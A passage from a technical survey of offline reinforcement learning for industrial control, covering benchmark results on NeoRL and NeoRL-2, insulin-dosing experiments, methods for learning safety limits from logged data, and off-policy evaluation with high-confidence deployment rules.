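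### Why the comparison should be with the noise-free baseline

Random variation makes a controller worse, so a log's average return is lower than the return of the controller the owner runs. A new policy can therefore beat the log and still perform worse than that controller. The table shows returns from the 2021 version for the high-quality baselines. The last three columns give results for each log size from CQL, which lowers the estimated value of rarely recorded actions.

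| Task | Noise-free baseline | Average in the log | CQL, 100 | CQL, 1,000 | CQL, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,020 | 7,836 | 8,643 | 9,346 | 8,738 |
| Hopper | 2,294 | 1,551 | 2,207 | 2,874 | 2,860 |
| Walker2d | 3,550 | 2,936 | 3,875 | 3,950 | 3,832 |
| Industrial Benchmark | −220,156 | −220,156 | −223,178 | −213,588 | −280,470 |

On the three robots, CQL beat the log's average in all nine cases but beat the noise-free baseline in only six. On the Industrial Benchmark, the task most like a process plant, it beat the baseline in one of three cases and did worst with the most data. Other methods lost more of their apparent advantage when compared with the noise-free baseline instead of the log. One method trained a policy in a learned model while keeping it close to a clone of the baseline. It beat the log on 78% of datasets and the noise-free baseline on 65%.

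### The results of 2021 and 2022

Seven learning methods, including plain imitation, were compared across the 52 datasets of the later version. Only CQL did significantly better than imitation or the noise-free baseline. The six methods other than imitation failed to beat imitation in 152 of 312 comparisons. MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, did significantly worse than imitation.

Qin and colleagues also compared gains over the logged policy on similar D4RL and NeoRL tasks, using medium-quality data. CQL gained 54.6 points on D4RL's Hopper task but 22.5 on NeoRL's, and 63.7 points on D4RL's Walker2d task but 14.3 on NeoRL's. Of the 12 gains they compared, 10 were smaller on NeoRL. The baselines differ between the two benchmarks, so NeoRL's narrower data may not explain the whole difference.

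Increasing the logs from 100 to 1,000 trajectories improved the average score of five of the seven methods, but a further increase to 10,000 improved only three. Qin and colleagues suggest that extra data from the same narrow range of behaviour adds little, as in the linear example.

For these results, the researchers tested every trained policy in the simulator and reported the best settings for each method, which an owner cannot do. In 2021 they also tried choosing policies from data alone on the nine Walker2d datasets. They used fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from logged transitions, and rescaled the true returns so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best scored 1. A policy picked at random would have scored 0.430 on average. The policy with the highest estimated value scored 0.091, and it was below the random average on all nine datasets. The best of the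 top five scored 0.334 on average. The estimated ranking had essentially no correlation with the true ranking.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value favours policies whose value is overestimated, which may explain why the selection did worse than chance. The 2022 version repeated the test on all 52 datasets with two evaluation methods, and CQL lost its lead under both. Imitation had the best average rank of the learning methods, about the same as that of the noise-free baseline. An owner who followed the whole procedure offline would therefore have done about as well by keeping the old controller.

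### NeoRL-2

In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added difficulties they had met in industrial projects. In their pipeline task, the controller adjusts a gate at the inlet of a 100-metre pipe, and the change takes time to reach the outlet. The target flow also changes about three times per run. In other tasks, wind pushes a landing rocket, the ground friction under a hopping robot varies from run to run, or insulin acts slowly on a simulated patient's blood sugar.

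All the logging policies are deterministic, so the log's average return is also the baseline's return. Most are partly trained neural networks. The exception is a PID controller, used for a task with two masses joined by springs and dampers. PID controllers are standard in industry and react to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Most tasks provide 100,000 training steps, which would take about a year to collect at one record every five minutes. A nuclear fusion task provides only 2,000, or about a week at the same rate.

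The scores in the table use the same 0-to-100 scale as D4RL. TD3+BC is a value-learning method that penalizes departures from the recorded actions, and MOBILE is one of the model-based methods from the previous section. The last column shows ACPO, a newer method from *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026). ACPO learns a copy of the baseline and, during training, adjusts how closely the new policy must follow it.

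| Task | Baseline | CQL | TD3+BC | MOBILE | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 69.3 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 95.2 |
| Blood sugar | 73.9 | 11.0 | 74.2 | 9.3 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 74.3 | 79.7 | 43.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopper, varying friction | 28.7 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Two masses | 56.6 | 70.2 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 74.9 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 5.0 | 61.8 |
| HalfCheetah with a safety limit | 73.6 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 8.7 | 67.1 |

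In the 2025 tests, no method reached 95, the score at which Gao and colleagues consider a task solved. TD3+BC beat the baseline on six of the seven tasks, but by more than five points on only two. None of the nine methods gained five points on more than half the tasks. Every method in the table did worse than the baseline on the robot with a safety limit, where breaking the limit ends the run with a large penalty. Model-based methods could fail badly, as when RAMBO, which trains its model to be pessimistic, scored −422 on this task.

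The PID task was the easiest to improve on. Every method beat the controller by 3 to 22 points, and even plain cloning gained more than 8. The *Dataset Card for NeoRL-2*, from Polixir, the company behind the benchmark, attributes this to the simple PID data. The controller's memory of past errors may also have helped by making the logs more informative. Gao and colleagues also left room for improvement by deliberately choosing a middling PID controller.

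### How far the gap has closed

Recent papers report higher scores on both benchmarks. The table shows averages for NeoRL's nine robot tasks, on the same scale from 0 to 100. The first two rows are calculated from the returns in the 2021 version.

| Policy | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, with noise | 40.7 | Qin and colleagues |
| Noise-free baseline | 48.0 | Qin and colleagues |
| CQL | 51.8 | Qiao and colleagues |
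| ROMI | 52.5 | Qiao and colleagues |
| NEUBAY | 64.7 | Ni and colleagues |
| VIPO | 73.3 | Ni and colleagues |

VIPO, a pessimistic model-based method from 2025, scores about halfway from the baseline to the expert, and CQL scores less than a tenth of the way. The comparison between the two papers is rough, partly because Qiao and colleagues limited every method to a million training steps.

VIPO's lead fits the expectation that narrow data favours pessimism. But when Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY, its average on these tasks fell at every weight they tried, from 64.7 without the penalty to 61.5 with the smallest weight and 42.5 with the largest. Removing the policy's memory raised the average slightly, to 66.8, but lowered it on D4RL, so a setting that works on one set of logs may be wrong for another.

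On NeoRL-2, ACPO averages 73.2 and the baseline 60.9, so ACPO closes about a third of the gap between the baseline and the expert. TD3+BC, the best earlier method, averages 64.1. ACPO gains more than ten points on four tasks and scores just above 95 on the pipeline, but each result is an average of only three training runs. ACPO scores below the baseline on the robot with a safety limit, the result that matters most to an owner with a hard temperature limit.

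In many simulated tasks, policies learned from narrow data can now beat a mediocre baseline, often by a useful margin. It is less clear that a controller's owner could identify those policies from logs alone. Ni and colleagues tuned their method in the true simulator, which they describe as common practice. Gao and colleagues chose each method's best settings the same way because they considered offline evaluation too unreliable. In the NeoRL tests, tuning without the simulator was enough to eliminate CQL's advantage.

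### Insulin dosing from PID-controlled data

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) avoided most of this tuning by leaving the algorithms' settings at their published values, because tuning would have meant trying out insulin doses on patients. They studied insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes, many of which use PID controllers. Their simulator models 30 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it as a substitute for pre-clinical trials.

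The baseline was a PID controller tuned separately for each patient. The researchers added slowly varying noise to its doses and a 10% error to the meal carbohydrate estimates, then recorded 100,000 steps per patient, or 208 days. They trained three offline methods on these logs, including BCQ, which considers only actions similar to the recorded ones. Time in range is the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl. Time below range is a more immediate danger than time above it.

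| Controller | Time in range | Time below range |
|---|---|---|
| PID baseline | 61.6% | 0.4% |
| TD3+BC | 65.3% | 0.2% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% |

TD3+BC gave patients an extra 53 minutes a day in the healthy range without more low readings. BCQ added slightly more time in range but more than doubled the time spent too low, and CQL, which did best on NeoRL, did worse than the PID controller. The researchers needed the simulator to tell which method to prefer. An owner without one would still have to choose an algorithm, even if no settings needed tuning.

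Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from better information. The learned policies received an estimate of the carbohydrates still being absorbed, while the PID controller reacted only to blood sugar. A conventional controller with the same information might have gained some of those 53 minutes too.

TD3+BC needed about 100 days of data to beat the baseline. With more than 1,000 days, the gain was 2.2 percentage points, no larger than with 208 days. The quality of the baseline mattered more than the amount of data. When the logs came from the 20th-best PID setting, TD3+BC still improved on that controller by 3.9 points, but its time in range was 13.2 points lower than when the logs came from the best setting.

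Gaps in the sensor data also lowered performance by up to 7.3 points. The researchers had filled each gap with the target blood sugar to keep the PID controller from overreacting, so the learner could not distinguish a missing reading from a perfect one. Many plant logs may contain similar substitutions, and an owner should check for them before training.

TD3+BC improved less on the blood-sugar task in NeoRL-2, gaining only 0.3 points. The log for that task came from a deterministic policy with no added noise. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the earlier finding that a little excitation can help more than a longer log.

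In later work, *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) uses records from real patients with a commercial closed-loop system. It estimates time in range by off-policy evaluation, the same kind of estimate that failed in NeoRL. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) again uses the simulator and PID data, but lets patients label parts of their own history to show which outcomes they prefer.

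### Simulated plants that never age

All these simulations use the same equations to produce the logs and to test the new policy. The pipe in NeoRL-2 doesn't clog and its gate doesn't wear. The friction under the hopping robot does vary, but it stays within the same range in the logs and the test, and the policy receives its exact value as an input. In a real server room, dust on the filters could create conditions that last year's log does not contain. Emerson and colleagues note that almost no blood-sugar simulator includes exercise, stress or illness.

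Gao and colleagues designed their simulators to reproduce particular difficulties, not to match real plants closely. The fusion simulator is a neural network fitted to data from a real device. A policy that exploits an error in that network would score highly in the benchmark but could still fail in the reactor.

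## Simulation experiments on safety limits, with and without recorded violations

In the NeoRL-2 tests, every method in the table did worse than the baseline on the robot with a safety limit. Those methods received the limit only as a penalty in the reward. Other research gives the learner a separate signal for the limit. This raises the question of how a learner can respect a limit that the old controller never broke.

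### Average limits and stepwise limits

Researchers call the earlier problem of maximising return within a cost budget a *constrained Markov decision process*. In symbols, the learner must

maximise J(π) subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ,

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and κ is the budget. Offline methods usually also require the new policy to stay close to the one that produced the log.

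A policy can meet an average limit of this kind and still overheat servers. If each minute above 27 °C counts as 1 before discounting, γ is 0.99 and κ is 1, the limit allows overheating in a random 1% of minutes, or about 14 minutes a day.

Many methods enforce the budget by penalising violations with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) describe a learner that maximises the return from the modified reward r − λ·(c − (1 − γ)κ). With the numbers above, each violating minute subtracts 0.99λ from the reward and each clean minute adds 0.01λ. The method raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it otherwise. This requires estimating the violations of a policy that nobody has run, and such estimates from old data are unstable. Chemingui and colleagues report that these methods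 often oscillate or settle on policies that get almost no reward. Their method uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by repeated trial which of several options works best, to choose among a few fixed values of λ. Two values were enough for strong benchmark results, and more than five added little.

A *stepwise* limit requires h(s) ≤ 0 in every state the policy visits, where h measures the violation, for example the temperature minus 27. Setting κ to zero in the average version has the same effect, because costs are never negative and so a total of zero means there were no violations. But Chemingui and colleagues point out that most methods designed for average budgets cannot handle very small ones.

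To meet a stepwise limit, a controller has to act early. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from a wall it is unharmed, but it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, however hard the driver brakes. Researchers call this a *safe-but-infeasible* state: it breaks no limit now, but no action can prevent a later violation. Formally, they define

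V_h(s) = min over policies of (max over future steps of h),

which is the worst violation that remains under the best possible policy. A state is *feasible* if V_h(s) ≤ 0, because some policy can then stay within the limit indefinitely.

### Learning from recorded violations

CPQ, or constraints-penalised Q-learning, learns a *cost critic* alongside the usual action values. The critic estimates the future cost of each action, and CPQ uses these estimates to screen actions while improving the policy. If slow fans seem to save the most but their estimated cost exceeds the budget, the learner must choose another speed. CPQ also deliberately overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, applying the same kind of pessimism to costs that CQL applies to rewards.

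The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction. It learns to predict the next action from the recent history and from the return and cost collected over the rest of the trajectory. In operation, the owner sets the return and cost as a request, such as 80 units of electricity and no overheated minutes. Some requests are impossible to satisfy, so during training CDT relabels some safe, low-return trajectories with higher returns. An over-ambitious request then tends to produce safe behaviour.

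FISOR estimates feasibility. It sets h to −1 in recorded states that respect the limit and to 25 in states that break it, then repeatedly applies the update

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

where s′ is the recorded next state and V_h(s′) is close to the lowest Q_h among the actions recorded there. If a violation is unavoidable k steps ahead, the result is at least −1 + 26γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 this stays positive for up to 324 steps, so at one step a minute the warning reaches more than five hours back. FISOR then trains the policy to maximise return in feasible states and to minimise violations everywhere else. (A later section covers a trial of FISOR on a cooling testbed.)

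Researchers usually compare these methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). Its tasks include steering robots around hazards, keeping them under a speed limit, making them run or circle within boundaries, and driving cars in traffic. The logs mix safe and unsafe trajectories, so they contain violations and the events that led to them.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* tests eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks, including its own method, FOCAL, which estimates feasibility as FISOR does but trains the policy differently. When deployed, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be infeasible and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated return. The table gives average return and cost for five methods. A return of 0 matches the worst trajectory in the log and 1 matches the best,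 while a cost of 1 uses up the budget.

| Method | Tasks within budget | Hazards and speed limits: return / cost | Running and circling: return / cost | Driving: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 of 26 | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| CPQ | 12 of 26 | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| CDT | 10 of 26 | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
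| FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

CPQ's 12 passes mean little because its return was zero or negative on all of those tasks. FOCAL has a higher return than FISOR in two of the three groups. In the driving tasks, FOCAL's return is about the same as FISOR's, but its cost is nearly three times as high.

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) estimate the feasible set in rounds. Their method, MoViL, starts with all states that break no limit. It then removes any state from which the recorded behaviour is unlikely to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. In the ideal case, a system in any state left after k rounds can stay safe for at least k more steps. The controller imitates the best fifth of the low-cost trajectories. Before each action, a learned safety check approves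 it or replaces it with the similar action that has the lowest predicted cost. On 17 of the DSRL tasks, MoViL averaged a return of 0.56 and a cost of 0.04 for running and circling, compared with 0.43 and 0.17 for FISOR. For driving, MoViL averaged a return of 0.58 and a cost of 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 for FISOR.

Wang and Zhang also mapped the feasible states of a simple simulated car, for which they could compute the true map numerically. FISOR rejected 5.5% of the feasible states but accepted no infeasible ones. MoViL rejected only 0.6% of the feasible states but accepted 0.4% of the infeasible ones. MoViL's map is more accurate overall, but an owner might still prefer FISOR's, since rejecting a feasible state only loses some savings.

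None of these scores measures whether a policy stays within the limit at every step. DSRL tests average cost per episode, so with a budget of 10, a policy can pass while breaking the limit in ten steps of every episode. Even MoViL's score of 0.04 corresponds to a cost of 0.4 per episode, which is low but not zero.

### A log without violations

A good baseline rarely breaks the limit, so its logs contain few violations for these methods to learn from. If every recorded cost is zero, CPQ's critic gives no basis for rejecting any familiar action. CDT has been trained only on zero-cost trajectories, so setting its target cost to zero adds no information. In FISOR, h = −1 everywhere, and the update gives (1 − γ)·(−1) + γ·(−1) = −1 for every state and action. FISOR therefore treats every state as feasible and only maximises return.

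Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, tested this by deleting every unsafe sample from the logs of 17 tasks with hazards or speed limits. FISOR exceeded the cost limit on all 17 tasks, averaging a cost of 10.70, or 107 violating steps per episode. On a task where a car has to press the right button, FISOR's cost was 28.01, compared with 0.26 in the FOCAL paper's tests on full logs, though the two papers' set-ups differ in some details. Restoring a tenth of the unsafe data lowered the 17-task average only to about 7.

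Deleting the violations leaves the safe-but-infeasible states in the log. Suppose engineers collect driving data and step in whenever a crash is imminent. Some recordings will end with the car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, with a cost of zero. If the reward favours speed, the learner will rank this state among the best in the log. Xue and colleagues describe the same problem in robot data, where people stop the machine just before a collision.

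The log of a cautious controller has a different gap. If the controller always starts braking 20 metres from the wall, the log contains no example, with or without a label, of a car travelling at 10 m/s when it is 8 metres from the wall.

### Simulating the missing violations

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, supplies the missing violations from a written safety rule and a dynamics model:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state from the log, and keep the five that do best on held-out data.
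2. Give a language model the safety rule in words, an explanation of the sensor readings, and an instruction to treat near-violations as unsafe too. It writes a short program that labels any state safe or unsafe.
3. Test the program. It should flag all of the known unsafe samples, of which there are at most 100, and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, give the language model the results and ask for a new version, up to ten times.
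4. Start from recorded states, simulate the current policy's actions with some random noise added, and keep the simulated data that contain a flagged state.
5. Learn feasibility from the recorded and simulated data together, but train the policy and the reward values on recorded data only.

For the simulated data, the feasibility update uses the worst prediction of the five networks:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), max over the networks of V_h(s′)}.

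If four networks predict that slower fans lead to a recoverable 25.5 °C and the fifth predicts an unrecoverable 26.8 °C, the action counts as unsafe.

In one task, a robot has to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program used almost exactly that distance as its threshold and flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, so the final version used 0.45 metres. In a task with a speed limit, the recorded speed was the speed at the end of each step, which could differ from the speed during it. The program therefore missed a few of the 100 known violations until its threshold was 15% below the limit. These programs do little more than compare a reading with a threshold, and one for a temperature limit would need only one line. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert could write such programs.

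PROCO can be added to several existing methods. The table shows averages over the 17 tasks with all violations deleted from the training logs. PROCO used the 100 unsafe samples per task only to check its programs. LSPC and CAPS are two other recent offline methods.

| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
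| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

Adding PROCO to FISOR cut violations by 94% and return by 72%. The combination had a higher return than plain imitation on only two tasks, and its return was about zero on both.

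The imitation row also shows how much these logs differ from a cautious controller's. A policy that copied only safe samples still broke the limit in 44 steps per episode. The original behaviour often broke the limits, and deleting the violations left in the steps leading up to them, which the policy learned to copy. A clone of a careful fan controller would not behave like this. The experiments therefore show how to learn safer behaviour from a risky log, which is a different problem from making a cautious controller more efficient.

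Most of the reduction in violations came from the written rule. When Xue and colleagues left out the dynamics model and used the program only to relabel the recorded states, the average cost fell to 1.27. Simulation reduced it further to 0.60. Leaving out the instruction to be cautious raised it to 1.51, and leaving out the tests of the program raised it to 1.45.

### Can a model of safe operation predict violations?

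PROCO trains its dynamics model on safe data and then relies on it to predict how the plant becomes unsafe. This can be reasonable because the model only has to predict that the car will reach the wall, not what happens in the crash, and because air at 27.5 °C behaves much like air at 26.5 °C. But the prediction also depends on actions the log may not contain.

Xue and colleagues' answer is to keep the simulations short. They prove a lower bound on the feasibility value of an infeasible state, and model error weakens that bound by an amount proportional to

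γᵗ·t·δ,

where t is the number of steps to the violation and δ is the model's error. The cautious program reduces t. If it labels everything within 3 metres of the wall unsafe, the car at 8 metres reaches a flagged state after 0.6 seconds of braking instead of 1.1. This has a price, because a car at 12 metres could stop 2 metres from the wall but now counts as lost.

The experiments support this argument. The standard version simulates only one step from each recorded state. With two steps, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 0.87, and with five, to 4.41. Nearly all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the average rose from 0.8 to 6.2. In the speed-limit tasks, where the model was more accurate, the average stayed at about 0.2.

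A simulated step can supply only the last step before a flagged state, and the feasibility update then propagates the warning back through the recorded transitions. The log must therefore contain states close to the flagged region, since one step cannot take a car from 8 metres away to the wall. The logs in these experiments contained such states because they came from trajectories that ended in violations.

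PROCO's requirement to flag at least 10% of the safe samples ensures every log has some flagged states, but it also makes the boundary depend on how the old controller behaved. If the server room never got warmer than 25 °C, the program would lower its threshold until a tenth of the recorded minutes exceeded it. The learned limit would then be at least two degrees below the real one, which would rule out much of the saving. The owner could drop this requirement and set the threshold at 26.5 °C, but one-step simulations from a room at 24 °C would then almost never reach it.

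Different plants can also produce identical logs. In the linear server room from before, the target is 24 °C. Suppose the fans can run at most one unit above their normal setting, and they go to maximum when the room is at 26.6 °C. In the first plant (a = 1.2, b = 0.5), the temperature still rises, slowly at first, and passes 27 °C after 45 minutes. In the second (a = 0.9, b = 0.25), it falls to about 26.1 °C within five minutes. If the old controller never ran the fans at maximum, its log cannot show whether the room can recover from 26.6 °C.

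Taking the worst of five predictions helps only if at least one network resembles the first plant. PROCO's main theorem assumes that the true dynamics are always among the ensemble's predictions, and the earlier example of 100 models that all predicted the wrong effect shows how this assumption can fail. Xue and colleagues also prove that, whatever the model error, adding PROCO to an existing method never makes that method overestimate the safety of a recorded state by more than it did before. However, without violations in the log, the existing method already considers every state safe.

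### Inferring the limit from what good behaviour avoids

Someone must state the safety rule for PROCO, but operators often have unwritten ones. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to recover an unknown limit from the behaviour of an expert who respects it.

If the expert earns the highest return possible within the limit, any alternative with a higher return must break the limit somewhere. The method fits a dynamics model to the expert's data and simulates 64 randomly altered versions of each sampled 24-step stretch. It keeps those whose predicted return, including the estimated value of the final state, is higher than that of the expert's own actions, and trains a network to classify them as violations.

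A second part of the training uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints. Roughly, if the expert stops where it could still gain by going further in some direction, the boundary is probably there. Both parts are necessary, because the network rejected every transition in the test data when trained with the simulated alternatives alone, and accepted too many on four of five tasks when trained with the equations alone.

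In four small mazes, the overlap between the true and inferred unsafe regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses data with possible violations, averaged 0.43. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the inferred limit violated the true limit in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 82 to 170 for ICSDICE. This is a large improvement, but 74 violations per 1,000 steps is far too many for a hard temperature limit.

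The title's "without unsafe data" applies only to inferring the limit. For that step, the robot experiments used 50,000 expert transitions, all within the limit. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues added 200,000 transitions from worse policies and used the inferred limit to filter them. Between 23% and 74% of these added transitions broke the true limit, depending on the task. They followed the same procedure as the earlier work to keep the results comparable, but an owner with a cautious log has no such data.

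The assumption of an optimal expert causes more trouble here because the baseline in the server room is wasteful. If the model correctly predicts that slower fans would save electricity, the method classifies slower fans as forbidden, since an optimal controller would otherwise have used them. It would turn the old controller's excessive caution into a safety limit.

The approach is more useful when the owner knows the form of the limit and has some near-optimal operation to learn from. In a simpler version, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a robot had to stay on one side of an unknown position and estimated that position from a single expert trajectory. The true value was −3.0 in both of their tests, and their estimates were −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The second error is cautious because it makes the permitted region smaller.

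### Knowledge from outside the log

The methods need different things from the log and from the owner.

| Method | What the log must contain | What the owner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ, CDT, FISOR, FOCAL, MoViL | Many violations and the steps before them | A cost for every recorded step |
| PROCO | States close to the limit | The limit in words, in terms of recorded measurements, and preferably a few known violations |
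| Zhang and colleagues | Near-optimal behaviour within the limit | The reward, as an exact formula |

PROCO requires the limit to depend on recorded measurements, which excludes, for example, a rack without a temperature sensor, unless other readings determine the rack's temperature. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the exact reward formula matters because the method uses the reward's slope as well as its value. When they replaced the formula with an ordinary network trained to predict the reward, violations on one robot rose from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000.

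The owner of a server room usually knows the limit and the price of electricity, but not how strongly the fans affect the temperature. Here the owner can apply the worst-case feasibility update to the range of plants described earlier, with b between 0.2 and 0.5, instead of to five networks. In the worst case, b = 0.5, the fans at full power can hold the room at any temperature up to 26.5 °C but not above it. The new controller would therefore have to keep the room at least half a degree below the limit, before any allowance for noise.

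## Judging a new policy from old data before it runs

Suppose one of these methods has produced a controller for the server room. Before switching it on, the owner wants to estimate its return and risk from the log alone, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. In theory this is easier than finding the controller, because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes, the log only has to cover what this one policy would do. In the survey, the decision to deploy depends on this estimate. A narrow interval above the baseline's return supports deployment, while a wide one means there isn't enough data to decide. In practice the estimates can be badly misleading. In the NeoRL tests, the policies with the highest estimated values did worse than a policy picked at random.

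### Reweighting the logged runs

*Importance sampling* estimates a policy's return without a model of the plant. The probability that a policy π produces a particular run τ is

P_π(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

The owner doesn't know the plant's terms, p and P, but they are the same whichever policy is in charge. Dividing the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the baseline cancels them and leaves the *importance weight*

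w(τ) = [π(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] · …

If R(τ) is the return of the run and P_b its probability under the baseline, then

J(π) = Σ P_π(τ)·R(τ) = Σ P_b(τ)·w(τ)·R(τ).

The average of w·R over the logged runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, as long as the baseline has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action at each of ten steps, and the baseline takes that action with probability 0.5. On average, one logged run in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step. A matching run gets a weight of 1,024, and all other runs get zero. With 1,000 logged runs, there is a 38% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is almost equal to that run's return. If the baseline takes the action with probability 0.1, only one run in ten billion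 matches, and if the baseline is deterministic and acts differently, no run matches.

Small policy changes cause the same problem over long runs. Suppose the baseline chooses between two fan speeds by coin toss, and the new policy chooses the slower one 60% of the time. The uneven weights reduce the log's *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. It falls by about a third over ten steps, and by a factor of about 80,000 over the 288 five-minute steps of a day.

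Some estimators have lower variance but a little bias. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, cap the weights. A lower cap reduces variance but increases bias.

Ordinary importance sampling counts any behaviour missing from the log as having zero return. That is cautious if returns run from 0 to 1. In the server room, the reward is the negative of the electricity used, so zero is the best possible score, and a policy that the log never matches would appear to use no power. The owner therefore has to rescale the returns before applying the method.

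### Keeping the baseline unless a lower bound clears it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned these weights into a rule for deployment. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their method works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and keep the rest for a single test.
2. Search the training set for a candidate policy that looks likely to pass the test.
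3. Compute a 95% lower bound on the candidate's return from the test runs.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches a required level, such as the baseline's return. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

The separate test set matters because a search tends to pick candidates that scored well by luck. If two bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing a test on the same data, the chance of approving a bad one could be as high as 10%, and a real search compares far more than two.

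The strictest version of the bound needs no assumption about the shape of the data. If X = w·R for each of n test runs, it is

mean of min(X, c) − √(2·ln(2/δ)·V / n) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the capped values and δ is the allowed failure probability. Capping X at c can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. In the ten-step example, a cap of 1,024 would keep the matching runs at full weight, but the last term alone would still subtract 0.1 after 88,000 test runs. A lower cap shrinks that term and throws away most of the credit for each match.

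On a simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the version using the strict bound approved a better policy after 900 runs. Restricting the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy reduced this to 400. A bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50 runs but has no strict guarantee. Every version approved a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. However, the tested policies chose their actions partly at random, which few plant controllers do.

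As with SPIBB, repeating the procedure adds risk. The paper limited the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds to 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. Later systems keep the same basic rule. For example, the driving agent in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) changes its policy only when a bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return exceeds the current policy's estimated return.

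Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, proves how much data any such rule needs when it knows the baseline's probabilities but assumes nothing about the plant. Let p be the share of logged runs that the new policy could have produced, and suppose the return of those runs can be as low as zero. One of Wang's bounds then implies that approval takes, on average, at least

ln(1/δ) / (p · ln(J(π) / J(π_b)))

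runs. If the new policy's true return is 0.8, the baseline's is 0.4 and δ is 0.05, this is about 4,400 runs for p = 1/1,024 and 43 billion for p = one in ten billion. A better estimator cannot get below this limit.

If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never takes, it can be approved only if it would still beat the baseline when all of those actions earn the worst possible reward. For example, if the baseline never runs the fans slowly on hot afternoons, we must assume that doing so overheats the servers. Assumptions about the plant can reduce the amount of data needed, but Wang also proves that a rule that needs less data because of such an assumption will approve bad policies too often if the assumption is false.

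### Filling the gaps with a learned model

*Fitted Q evaluation* makes such an assumption by training a network to generalise from recorded actions to unrecorded ones. It adjusts action values until they satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, π(s′))].

This is the Q-learning equation with the new policy's action in place of the maximum. It does not select for overestimated actions, but π(s′) may still be an action that does not appear in the log.

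A *model-based estimate* is the average return from simulating the new policy in a learned dynamics model. Running more simulations reduces random variation in the estimate but not the model's bias. In the linear server room, for example, a model could fit the log perfectly and still wrongly predict that the gentler controller would settle.

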